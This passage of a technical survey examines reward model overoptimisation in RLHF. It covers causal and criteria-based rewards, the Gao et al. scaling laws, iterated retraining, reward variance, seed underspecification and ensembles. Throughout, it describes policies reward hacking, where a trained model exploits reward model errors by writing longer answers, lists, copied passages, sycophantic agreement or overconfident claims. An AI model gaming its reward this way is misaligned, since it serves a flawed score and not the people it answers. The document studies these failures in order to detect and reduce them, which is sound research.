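It isn't clear why the method works so well here, because the planted phrase did predict the choices in the training data. Nothing in the comparisons marks it as incidental, so CausalRM could have put it in the quality list. A penalty on how much information this list holds may have helped keep the phrase out, but it doesn't separate causes of human preference from reliable coincidences either. The result is therefore good evidence about this phrase, but it doesn't guarantee that the method will work on other shortcuts.

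CausalRM also has practical drawbacks. Yang and colleagues had to retrain the whole reward model with three extra networks, and the loss has four more settings to tune. Accuracy on one of the two familiar maths benchmarks fell from 60.2% to 58.4%, even though the average improved.

### Scoring against written criteria

A more restrictive approach limits what the comparisons can teach. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, had a language model turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 separate criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. They used the 89 that were most relevant to their experiments. A language model scores a response on each one, and the reward is a weighted sum:

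reward = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + w₈₉ × score₈₉.

The researchers fitted the weights to rankings that a language model had produced using the constitution as a guide. They could then inspect and change each weight. The fitted reward favoured sycophancy, so they replaced this incentive with a penalty. Models trained on the corrected reward were much less sensitive to users' stated opinions, including on topics left out of training.

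This succeeds where removing a direction failed, partly because the judge scores sycophancy by comparing the response with fresh responses to the same prompt without the user's opinion. The fresh responses should still support the user's view if the original agreement was sincere, but not if it was flattery. In another experiment, Gaebler and colleagues fitted rewards to labels with a gender bias. Standard reward models reproduced most of the bias, while the criteria-based reward passed on substantially less because it could fit the labels using only the written criteria.

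Overfitting is also much less of a concern with 89 weights instead of billions. But generalising to new responses now depends on the language model that scores the criteria, and any biases it has can still affect the result. In these experiments, the same model scored the criteria, ranked the responses and was then trained. Scoring also takes a lot of compute, since each response needs judgements on many criteria, and some of those require generating new responses. When the task was balancing helpfulness against harm, the reward for two of the three models tested agreed with conventional reward models about as often as conventional reward models agreed with each other. Agreement was lower for the third model and on other tasks.

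### When removing one bias strengthens another

Correcting one bias can make a policy exploit a different one. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama chat model with Skywork's Llama-based reward model, and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. The policy's responses became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and it answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed when the researchers trained the policy without the penalty. The same reward model had penalised hedging heavily in Fein and colleagues' tests, which may be why the policy became more confident.

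Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no score measured on a fixed set of test responses can show whether a remedy has removed a bias, shifted the policy towards another one, or gone too far. This holds even if the true quality of every test response is known. Two corrected reward models can give the same results on the test set but differ on the responses a policy learns to write. None of the 30 published remedies they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift. They recommend testing a remedy on responses selected or written under the corrected reward, using at least two different policies, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together.

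## Seventeen reward models used to train one policy

To test how a reward model performs under optimisation, researchers have to judge the responses that a policy writes at many points during training. This takes more human labels than most projects can afford. To avoid this expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human labellers. Three years later, Malik and colleagues trained one policy with 17 different reward models, and those with the highest benchmark scores produced some of the worst results.

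### A simulated labeller and two curves

Gao and colleagues treated the score from the 6-billion-weight InstructGPT reward model as the true measure of quality and called it the gold score. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the response with the higher gold score as the preferred one. They then trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights on 90,000 of these pairs and optimised a 1.2-billion-weight policy against each. The gold score of the policy's responses rose and then fell, while the trained reward model's score kept rising.

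Two simple formulas fitted the gold score well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, then

best-of-n: gold score = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d (α − β log d).

The researchers fitted α and β to the results. Roughly, α measures how much quality the policy gains as it starts to move, and β measures how quickly those gains shrink.

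For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing from 1,000 responses gives 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and its square root, d, is 2.43. With invented values of 0.8 for α and 0.2 for β, the gold score peaks at 0.80 when d is 2, or about 147 responses, then falls to 0.76 at 1,000 responses and 0.53 at 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n gold score after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

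If a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent random noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, then on average half of any increase in the score is real improvement and half is noise. This kind of error doesn't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to distribution shift. For example, a reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the range where longer answers were better.

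One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, a reward model with 12 million weights scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model gave that answer 0.48. Out of 100, the small model's top response was a description of a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model scored at −0.34. Out of 30,000, its top response was an explanation of potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge, so the gold model is imperfect too. The gold model also came from the same GPT-3 series as the models it was used to test, and any errors they shared would not show up as overoptimisation.

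### Larger reward models, more comparisons

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they remained useful for longer. In reinforcement learning, the same α fitted reward models of every size, so larger ones didn't improve the policy faster at the start. As in the earlier OpenAI work, size and the quality of pretraining changed together.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of all sizes did little better than guessing. Larger models needed almost as many comparisons as smaller ones to improve on this, although Gao and colleagues note that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this finding. To check whether the small datasets gave too few weight updates, they made four passes over 2,000 comparisons. This lowered the validation loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, compared with 0.693 for guessing. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655, so the reward models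 needed more distinct examples rather than more passes over the same ones.

A 6-billion-weight policy started out better and gained less than a 1.2-billion-weight one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

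The reinforcement learning formula also fits policies trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's judgements and found that the formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain.

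Gao and colleagues could not find an equally clean rule for how the curves change with the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues, whose experiments showed peak quality growing with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, proposed one in 2026. In their selection model, the best possible gain is about

σ √(2 × min{K, log(pM)}),

where σ is the spread in quality between responses, K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all responses that are suitable for a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities in the brackets sets the limit. K should therefore be about log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons and a larger one invites overoptimisation.

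The factor p is a crude measure of how much comparisons on one prompt help with another. With M = 300,000 comparisons, log(pM) is 12.6 nats if p = 1 and 8.0 nats if p = 0.01. Ten times as many comparisons add only 2.3 nats in either case. Aouad and colleagues' evidence comes from best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, and they have not yet tested the rule by training a policy.

### Retraining the reward model as the policy moves

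If a reward model fails because the policy has moved away from the reward model's training data, developers can collect new comparisons of the policy's latest responses and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is β d log k higher than with a single round. A second round adds 0.69 βd, a third 0.41 βd and a fourth 0.29 βd. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that each round starts with the policy from the previous one.

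In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a 410-million-weight policy. In each round, the policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-weight gold model labelled the pairs. The researchers then trained a new 70-million-weight reward model, always from the same checkpoint with a fresh random head, and used it to train the policy.

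In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergences, although some overoptimisation remained. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, in line with the shrinking gains Gao and colleagues predicted.

Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. Part of the advantage came from having more data, since the pool had grown to 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also avoided the collapse seen in the first round. They had no more data than the first reward model, so comparing the policy's newer responses must also have helped.

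Continuing from the previous round's policy, which the prediction assumes, worked badly. Once a policy had overoptimised, better reward models in later rounds often didn't fix it, partly because its responses had become less varied. Restarting from the SFT model each round was the most reliable option, even though it discarded the earlier training. Stopping each round before the gold score fell might have made continuing work better. The models were very small and all the labels came from another reward model, so the number of useful rounds could be different with human labels and larger models.

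### One Tulu policy, 17 reward models

The studies by Gao and colleagues and by Wolf and colleagues each used reward models from a single family. Malik and colleagues varied both the starting model and the comparisons, and asked whether scores on RewardBench 2 predict how useful a reward model is in practice.

The researchers first tested the reward models with best-of-n sampling. The SFT version of Tulu 3 8B generated 16 responses to each prompt in seven tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following, and each of 113 reward models selected the response it scored highest. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they selected. The researchers had also tried generating responses with stronger chat models, but too many of those responses were correct, so the choice of reward model made less difference. The high correlation therefore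 applies to a policy that often makes mistakes.

Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu SFT model separately with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and prompts from the Tulu preference data. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained with DPO on the Tulu comparisons reached 60.3. For each reward model, they reported the best checkpoint from several runs.

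| Reward models | How many | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu starting model, Tulu data included | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu starting model, flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu starting model, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct starting model | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

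Very bad reward models produced bad policies, but in the first row, a gap of almost 19 points on the benchmark hardly affected the policy. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score in that row was trained for three passes over its data at a high learning rate, and it was the worst of the nine at best-of-16. The policy trained with it still scored 60.2.

The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16, yet two of them barely improved the policy. One of those two can be compared closely with two Tulu-based reward models, which Malik and colleagues trained on the same Tulu comparisons with the same learning rate and number of passes. The policies trained with the Tulu-based reward models scored 59.5 and 60.3, while the policy trained with the Llama-based one scored 56.4, so changing the starting model lost more than half of the improvement.

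Malik and colleagues describe this as an effect of lineage, but the two lineages are closely related. Ai2 and Meta both built their chat models on the same pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, so the starting models differ only in their post-training. All 17 reward models also used the policy's tokeniser, because mixing tokenisers is awkward in PPO. The experiment therefore can't show what happens with a reward model from a different family, such as Qwen.

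The two reward models trained only on Skywork data show a smaller loss. Skywork's prompts differ from those used in PPO, but that may not be the whole reason. Its data also have different responses and labels and fewer than a third as many comparisons, and these two reward models were among the weaker ones at best-of-16.

### Does the reward model need to know what the policy knows?

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) explained in *Llama 2* that starting a reward model from a checkpoint of the chat model it will train gives both models the same knowledge from pretraining. Otherwise, the reward model might fail to recognise an invented fact and reward the policy for stating it confidently, which could teach the policy to make things up.

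The RewardBench 2 experiment supports the practice but not this explanation of it. The Tulu- and Llama-based reward models had the same pretraining, and when trained on the same Tulu comparisons, the best Llama-based one was slightly better at spotting factual errors (75.4% against 74.3%). Missing knowledge therefore probably didn't cause the weaker policies. The match also doesn't have to be exact. Two of the successful reward models started from the final Tulu checkpoint, which had been through two more training stages than the policy, and the policies trained with them scored 59.8 and 59.9.

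Several other explanations remain:

- A Tulu-based reward model may represent Tulu's way of writing more accurately, and so remain reliable for longer as the policy changes. The Llama-based ones ranked the original policy's responses very well in best-of-16, so on this account they must have failed on the responses that PPO produced later.
- Since reward models slightly favour their own starting model's writing, a Llama-based one may have pushed the policy towards Llama's style at the expense of correct answers.
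- The reward models' scores may differ in size. Doubling the gaps between scores has the same effect on the objective as halving the KL penalty, so one penalty may not suit every reward model. Malik and colleagues also tried a weaker penalty and the difference remained, but this would not help a reward model whose scores were already too far apart.
- The Llama-based reward models may have separated the policy's typical responses too little for it to learn quickly.

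Simple overoptimisation late in training is less likely, because Malik and colleagues took the best checkpoint, which would come from before any decline, and even this was sometimes less than half a point above the starting policy. The results come from only three Llama-based reward models, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the last possibility on the list in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They define reward variance for a prompt as the average squared difference between the reward of each response the policy writes and the policy's average reward on that prompt. It is high when the reward model gives those responses clearly different rewards, whereas accuracy depends only on how the reward model ranks them.

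Suppose a policy writes a good and a bad response to a prompt, each half the time. If each response has its own logit, then training pushes that logit by

probability of the response × (its reward − the average reward).

A reward model that scores the two responses 0.9 and 0.1 raises the good response's logit at a rate of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. One that scores them 0.55 and 0.45 raises it at 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, an eighth as fast. Both reward models are perfectly accurate, but their variances are 0.16 and 0.0025.

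Multiplying the second model's scores by eight would solve the problem here, but it would not help a reward model that uses most of its range to separate responses this policy rarely writes. Razin and colleagues therefore put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. They also proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in inverse proportion to the cube root of the variance. Reducing the variance by a factor of 64, as in the example, quadruples this minimum time.

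They trained a 2.8-billion-weight Pythia policy and used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM, varying how many of the comparisons used the policy's own responses. They also squeezed ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order, which gave a perfectly accurate reward with low variance. The table leaves out two of the five trained models.

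| Reward used to train the policy | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

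The squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the trained reward models raised true quality faster than the true reward did. After the first pass, the improvement in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures cover only six reward models, one of which was built to be perfectly accurate with low variance, so the negative correlation isn't a general rule. With longer training, true quality stopped rising sooner under the trained reward models and sometimes fell.

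Variance also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from one policy to another. High variance alone was not enough. The least accurate of the four had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised the score it gave the most, but true quality didn't improve to match.

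These results help explain why benchmark accuracy predicted success in best-of-n but not in PPO. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. Reinforcement learning also uses the gaps between scores. Low variance could explain the Llama-based reward models' poor results, since their policies stayed close to where they started, but Malik and colleagues don't report the variances. A policy that learned quickly from misleading rewards could also end up with similar test scores. Comparing how fast each reward model's own score rose during training would distinguish these two explanations.

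### Reward errors that do no harm

The rule for how fast a logit moves also implies that some reward errors matter much more than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for a simplified policy with a single prompt and logits that are linear in fixed features of each response.

They found that an error in a response's reward usually does no harm if the reward is still below the policy's initial average, because training will generally not make that response more likely. The exception is when the response is actually the best one. Errors on responses that the policy almost never writes also have little effect, since training pushes a response up or down in proportion to its probability.

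Some reward model errors help training. Suppose a policy gives a bad answer with probability 0.69, a mediocre one with probability 0.30 and an excellent one with probability 0.01, and their true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.16. Training pushes the mediocre answer's logit up at 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.102 and the excellent one's at 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.008, so the policy first shifts towards mediocre answers. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of 0, the average drops to 0.01 and only the excellent answer's logit rises. Shang and colleagues proved that a policy trained on the true reward can remain stuck near mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time.

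They used these results to design versions of ranking accuracy that give more weight to harmful mistakes. In tests with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, the new measures usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

The result about rare responses doesn't rule out overoptimisation. The proof covers only responses whose initial probability is below a threshold, which shrinks exponentially with the length of training. A mistake on an unusual response may therefore be harmless in a short run but matter in a longer one, once training has made such responses common.

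### How quickly errors can grow

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put a limit on how much damage such a change can do. With true rewards between 0 and 1, they proved that

error in the policy's average reward ≤ C × (typical error on the reward model's training distribution).

The typical error is the root-mean-square error. C compares the policy's responses with those in the reward model's training distribution. If the prompts are the same, C² is the sum, over all responses, of the policy's probability squared divided by the training probability.

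The two-response example from the introduction shows how C grows. The policy starts with a probability of 0.9 for the dull response and 0.1 for the good one. If training moves these to 0.55 and 0.45, C² = 0.55²/0.9 + 0.45²/0.1 = 2.36, so C is about 1.5. A typical error of 0.05 then causes an error of at most 0.08 in the average reward. If the policy always gives the good response, C² is 1/0.1 = 10 and the limit is 0.16. But if the policy settles on a response that started with a probability of one in a million, C is 1,000 and the limit is 50, which is too large to be useful when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

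A change of prompts has a similar effect. Tang and colleagues showed that C is at most the product of two factors, one for the shift in prompts and one for the shift in responses, so two moderate shifts can combine into a large one. NVIDIA reported in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) that prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data made reinforcement learning unstable, and that a reward model with 72 billion weights was more robust than smaller ones. Gao and colleagues had also found that quality declined more slowly with larger reward models.

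However, the bound can't explain the lineage effect. C depends only on the policy and the training data, so for the same policy and comparisons it is identical for a Tulu-based and a Llama-based reward model. The starting model can affect the bound only through the error on the training distribution, and the Llama-based models appeared to be more accurate. The bound also covers the worst case, in which the reward model's mistakes fall on the responses the policy produces. Two reward models with the same typical error can make mistakes on different responses, and the starting model may influence which ones.

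In the RewardBench 2 experiment, PPO helped most when the reward model shared the policy's lineage and had been trained on the Tulu data. The nine reward models that met both conditions raised the policy's average score by 6.0 points. The two trained only on Skywork's data raised it by 3.7 points, and the three from the other lineage by 1.5. Best-of-16 sampling showed no such penalty for the other lineage, but it moves the policy by only 1.8 nats, and the reward model scores only the original policy's own responses.

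## Twenty-five reward models that differ only in random seed

Two starting models can lead to different mistakes even if they share an architecture, a training recipe and a source of text. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained the same language model several times with different random seeds and built reward models from the results. The reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons but often differed in which new response they scored highest. The researchers then tested whether an ensemble of several reward models would cancel out their mistakes.

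### Five pretraining runs and five fine-tuning runs

The researchers used T5, an older Google language model that learns by filling in missing pieces of text. They pretrained it from scratch at three sizes, with five seeds for each. The seed set the model's initial weights and determined which web pages it was trained on, because no run was long enough to cover the whole collection. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, changing only the fine-tuning seed, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task.

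One task used the comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected, and another used comparisons of replies from a helpful assistant. The third task was factual news summaries, for which the reward models learned from pairs of texts labelled for whether one supports the other, not from comparisons. In each task, the standard deviation in accuracy among the 25 models was at most 1.2 percentage points.

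The researchers then had each reward model choose the best of 16 new responses to each prompt. The table shows how often two models chose the same response.

| Task | Weights | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Same choice, same pretraining seed | Same choice, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3% | 69.5% | 44.7% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7% | 65.1% | 39.4% |
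| Summaries | 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8% | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| Assistant | 220 million | 66.7 ± 0.7% | 62.0% | 40.6% |
| Assistant | 770 million | 68.5 ± 0.4% | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| Assistant | 3 billion | 69.2 ± 0.6% | 54.7% | 43.6% |

Random choices would match 6% of the time, so the reward models had learned a lot in common. But two models with different pretraining seeds chose different responses more than half the time. These disagreements would do little harm if the two responses were equally good, so the researchers also checked how the reward models scored each other's choices.

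With the 3-billion-weight models, a single summary scored 0.67 on average. When a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its picks 2.88 on average. Models with the same pretraining seed scored those picks 2.63, and models with a different one scored them 2.35. The improvement over a single summary was therefore only about three-quarters as large when scored by models with a different pretraining seed as when scored by the selecting model. Picking the highest score favours responses that the selecting model overrates, and models from the same pretraining run tend to overrate them too.

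During reinforcement learning on summaries, the reward models increasingly disagreed about how to rank the policy's responses, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the pretraining seeds differed. Some of the increase may be because a trained policy's responses are harder to tell apart, as they were in OpenAI's summarisation work, but that wouldn't explain why the pretraining seed mattered.

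### What the comparisons leave undecided

Eisenstein and colleagues describe this as underspecification, meaning that many models fit the training data equally well but disagree on new data. The comparisons constrain the scores of responses like those in the dataset. The score of an unusual response depends on where the model's hidden representation places it, which pretraining largely determines.

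In the earlier two-number representation, the first number is high for answering the question and the second for dodging it, and the head weights are (0.71, −0.71). Suppose two pretraining runs represent all ordinary responses identically, so their reward models have the same loss and the same held-out accuracy. The policy then produces a tidy list that barely addresses the question. If one run represents the list as (0.7, 0.3) and the other as (0.3, 0.7), their reward models score it 0.28 and −0.28. No comparison in the dataset resembles the list, so training doesn't correct either score. Two reward models fine-tuned from the same run start with the same representation of the list and will probably make the same mistake.

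The fine-tuning seed, which sets the reward head's initial weights and the order of the data, also matters. It seems to matter more in larger models, since agreement between models with the same pretraining seed fell with size, while agreement between models with different pretraining seeds changed much less.

Language models with newer designs than T5's also vary with the seed. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) pretrained Pythia models of five sizes with nine new seeds each. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was generally consistent across seeds, but agreement on individual answers was only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The largest models had 410 million weights, and the researchers did not turn them into reward models.

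### Putting scores on a common scale

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the results. This takes some care, because the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine the constant that each model adds to all its scores for a prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed the constant by adding a small penalty to the loss:

penalty = 0.01 × [r(chosen) + r(rejected)]².

The penalty is 420 for scores of 103 and 102 but 0 for scores of 0.5 and −0.5, although the gap is the same. Training therefore centres each pair of scores near zero.

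The researchers compared four ways of combining scores. The mean weights all the scores equally, while the median is unaffected by how extreme the highest and lowest are. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean penalises disagreement between the models, and the minimum uses only the lowest score. Here is an example with three reward models and three responses.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Median | Mean minus deviation | Minimum |
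|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.8 |
| Bad answer that one model overrates | 3.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.2 | −0.33 | 0.1 |
| Bad answer that all models overrate | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.92 | 1.9 |

The mean ranks the second response above the good answer, and the other three rules correct this. None of them corrects the error on the third response, because all the models make it.

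Now suppose model 1 scores every response to this prompt 5 points lower, a constant shift that doesn't reflect quality. The means of the first two responses fall equally, so their order by mean stays the same. But model 1 now always gives the lowest score, which is −4.0 for the good answer and −1.4 for the second response. Ranking by the minimum or by the mean minus the deviation now puts the second response above the good answer.

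In the experiments, the choice of rule made little difference, and the mean was usually best or close to it. The more cautious rules did slightly better with the smallest reward models on summaries.

### How much the ensembles helped

The researchers built two kinds of ensemble, each with five reward models. The members of a pretraining ensemble each came from a different pretraining run, while those of a fine-tuning ensemble all came from the same run. The researchers used a larger T5 reward model to measure how often the selected response beat one from the SFT model. The table shows the results for ensembles that used the mean.

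| Task | Weights per model | Single reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64 | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, best of 64 | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, best of 64 | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant, best of 32 | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant, best of 32 | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
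| Assistant, best of 32 | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Pretraining ensembles gained roughly twice as much as fine-tuning ensembles on summaries, and somewhat less than twice as much on the assistant task. The judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it may share their errors. The researchers therefore repeated the test for the largest reward models with PaLM 2 as the judge, a language model that had not been trained on those comparisons. Both kinds of ensemble still beat single reward models, but the advantage of pretraining ensembles was statistically significant only on summaries.

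The difference could be much larger in reinforcement learning. On the assistant task with the smallest reward models, halving the weight of the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the judge's average score from 1.03 to −0.35 for policies trained with a single reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 with a fine-tuning ensemble, and only from 1.75 to 1.22 with a pretraining ensemble. But on summaries, with the largest reward models and the weakest penalty, the two kinds of ensemble scored almost the same, 2.36 and 2.37, while single models scored 1.73.

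Earlier work had suggested that pretraining diversity would matter. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) made ensembles by fine-tuning one pretrained model with different random heads and different samples of the comparisons. They hoped to save labelling effort by asking people to label the pairs on which the members disagreed most, but this worked no better than choosing pairs at random. In a test with known label probabilities, the correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, even with 42 members. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model, and suggested pretraining several.

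In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues were more optimistic about fine-tuning ensembles. They trained small Pythia reward models on labels from a gold model with 7 billion weights, and sometimes flipped a quarter of the labels at random. In best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved the final result by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Even with 12,500 responses to choose from, quality did not decline when they scored each response by the ensemble's lowest reward or penalised disagreement among its models, but it did decline when they used the mean and labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, using the lowest reward or penalising disagreement prevented overoptimisation only when combined with a small KL penalty.

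The noise may partly explain why their results were better. Randomly flipped labels contain no pattern for every member to learn, so an ensemble can average out the errors they cause. Human choices can contain a consistent preference for length or confident wording, and averaging doesn't remove an error that every member has learned.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

Scoring a response with an ensemble of five reward models requires running all five. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by fine-tuning several reward models from the same pretrained model and averaging their weights into one model. On a summarisation task, a policy trained with the averaged model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time.

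If only the reward heads differ, averaging weights is the same as averaging scores, because the score is linear in the head's weights. When all the weights differ, averaging them works only if the models have stayed similar enough. Ramé and colleagues found that models with shared pretraining usually meet this condition, while models trained from scratch do not. For example, two separately pretrained models might represent quality and length in opposite order, so the head that rewards only quality is (1, 0) in one model and (0, 1) in the other. The average of these heads, (0.5, 0.5), rewards quality and length equally in either model.

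Weight averaging therefore can't combine the members of a pretraining ensemble. To add some variety, Ramé and colleagues started reward models from different checkpoints of one supervised fine-tuning run. Other low-compute methods also use a single pretrained model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three reward heads on one shared network, and *UMM-RM* (2025) trains several expert sub-networks inside a reward model and then merges them.

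### Errors that every member shares

Even the pretraining ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. On the assistant task, the share of responses written as lists rose to about half for the policy trained with the ensemble and for three of the five policies trained with its individual members. Several reward models favoured lists even though people's choices didn't obviously favour them. Only about 8% of the responses in the comparisons were lists, and lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected responses.

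On the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. The comparisons slightly favoured length and copying, and training greatly exaggerated both. Policies trained to be factual wrote shorter news summaries with fewer numbers, which left fewer details to get wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models disagree about borderline cases like those in the training data, but extrapolate in the same way when a policy's outputs move far from that data.

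Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula to show how shared errors limit an ensemble. If J members have errors of equal size, and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ, then averaging their scores reduces random error as much as averaging this many independent members:

effective number = J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ].

When the correlation between members' errors is ρ = 0.5, four members are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and a hundred to 1.98. Afrin and Shihab measured an effective number of about 1.5 for an ensemble of four public models. But they estimated the errors by comparing the scores with those of another learned model, and they proved that noise in such a reference is indistinguishable from an error that all members share. The true number could therefore be higher.

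The reward models' scores alone, including how much they disagree, can't reveal an error that all the models share. If every model overrates lists by 1 point, the scores are the same as if lists really were 1 point better. Finding the error requires outside evidence, such as human judgements or a program that checks answers.

Afrin and Shihab combined the scores of five public reward models to choose among a small language model's 32 attempts at each of 120 maths problems. At least one attempt was correct for 37% of the problems. Choosing the attempt with the highest mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the single reward model that had done best on separate data. None of the more elaborate rules for combining scores was clearly better than the mean, which agrees with what Eisenstein and colleagues found. The test was small, so it can't rule out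 modest differences.

### Independent pretraining or public models

Pretraining an ensemble is expensive. *Pythia* (2023) did not repeat its training with different seeds because 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million in computing. However, the members of an ensemble can be smaller than the single model they replace. In the best-of-64 test on summaries, five 770-million-weight reward models from different pretraining runs did about as well as one with 3 billion weights, scoring 85.0% against its 85.3%. On the assistant task they did slightly better, with 79.2% against 77.9%. Pretraining the five smaller models takes roughly 1.3 times as much computation as pretraining the larger one, if each is trained on the same amount of text. Gleave and Irving had suggested replacing one large model with several smaller ones. This is less attractive for current models if a larger starting model has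 abilities that none of the smaller ones has.

Combining reward models from different public families requires no new pretraining, and an ensemble could benefit from the differences in their weaknesses. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models from five series on pairs of a good response and one designed to exploit reward models. The models preferred the good response between 67.5% and 84.1% of the time on average, and they were vulnerable to different types of attack. But many models share some biases. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested preferred direct answers to hedged ones, so averaging them would keep that bias.

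Evidence from language models used as solvers and judges also suggests that using different model families adds limited diversity. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), the average correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for different models in one family, and 0.47 across families. By the formula above, five answers would be worth about 1.3, 1.6 and 1.7 independent ones. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge made more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes did. Developers would therefore do better to measure how often candidate reward models make the same mistakes than to judge by model family.

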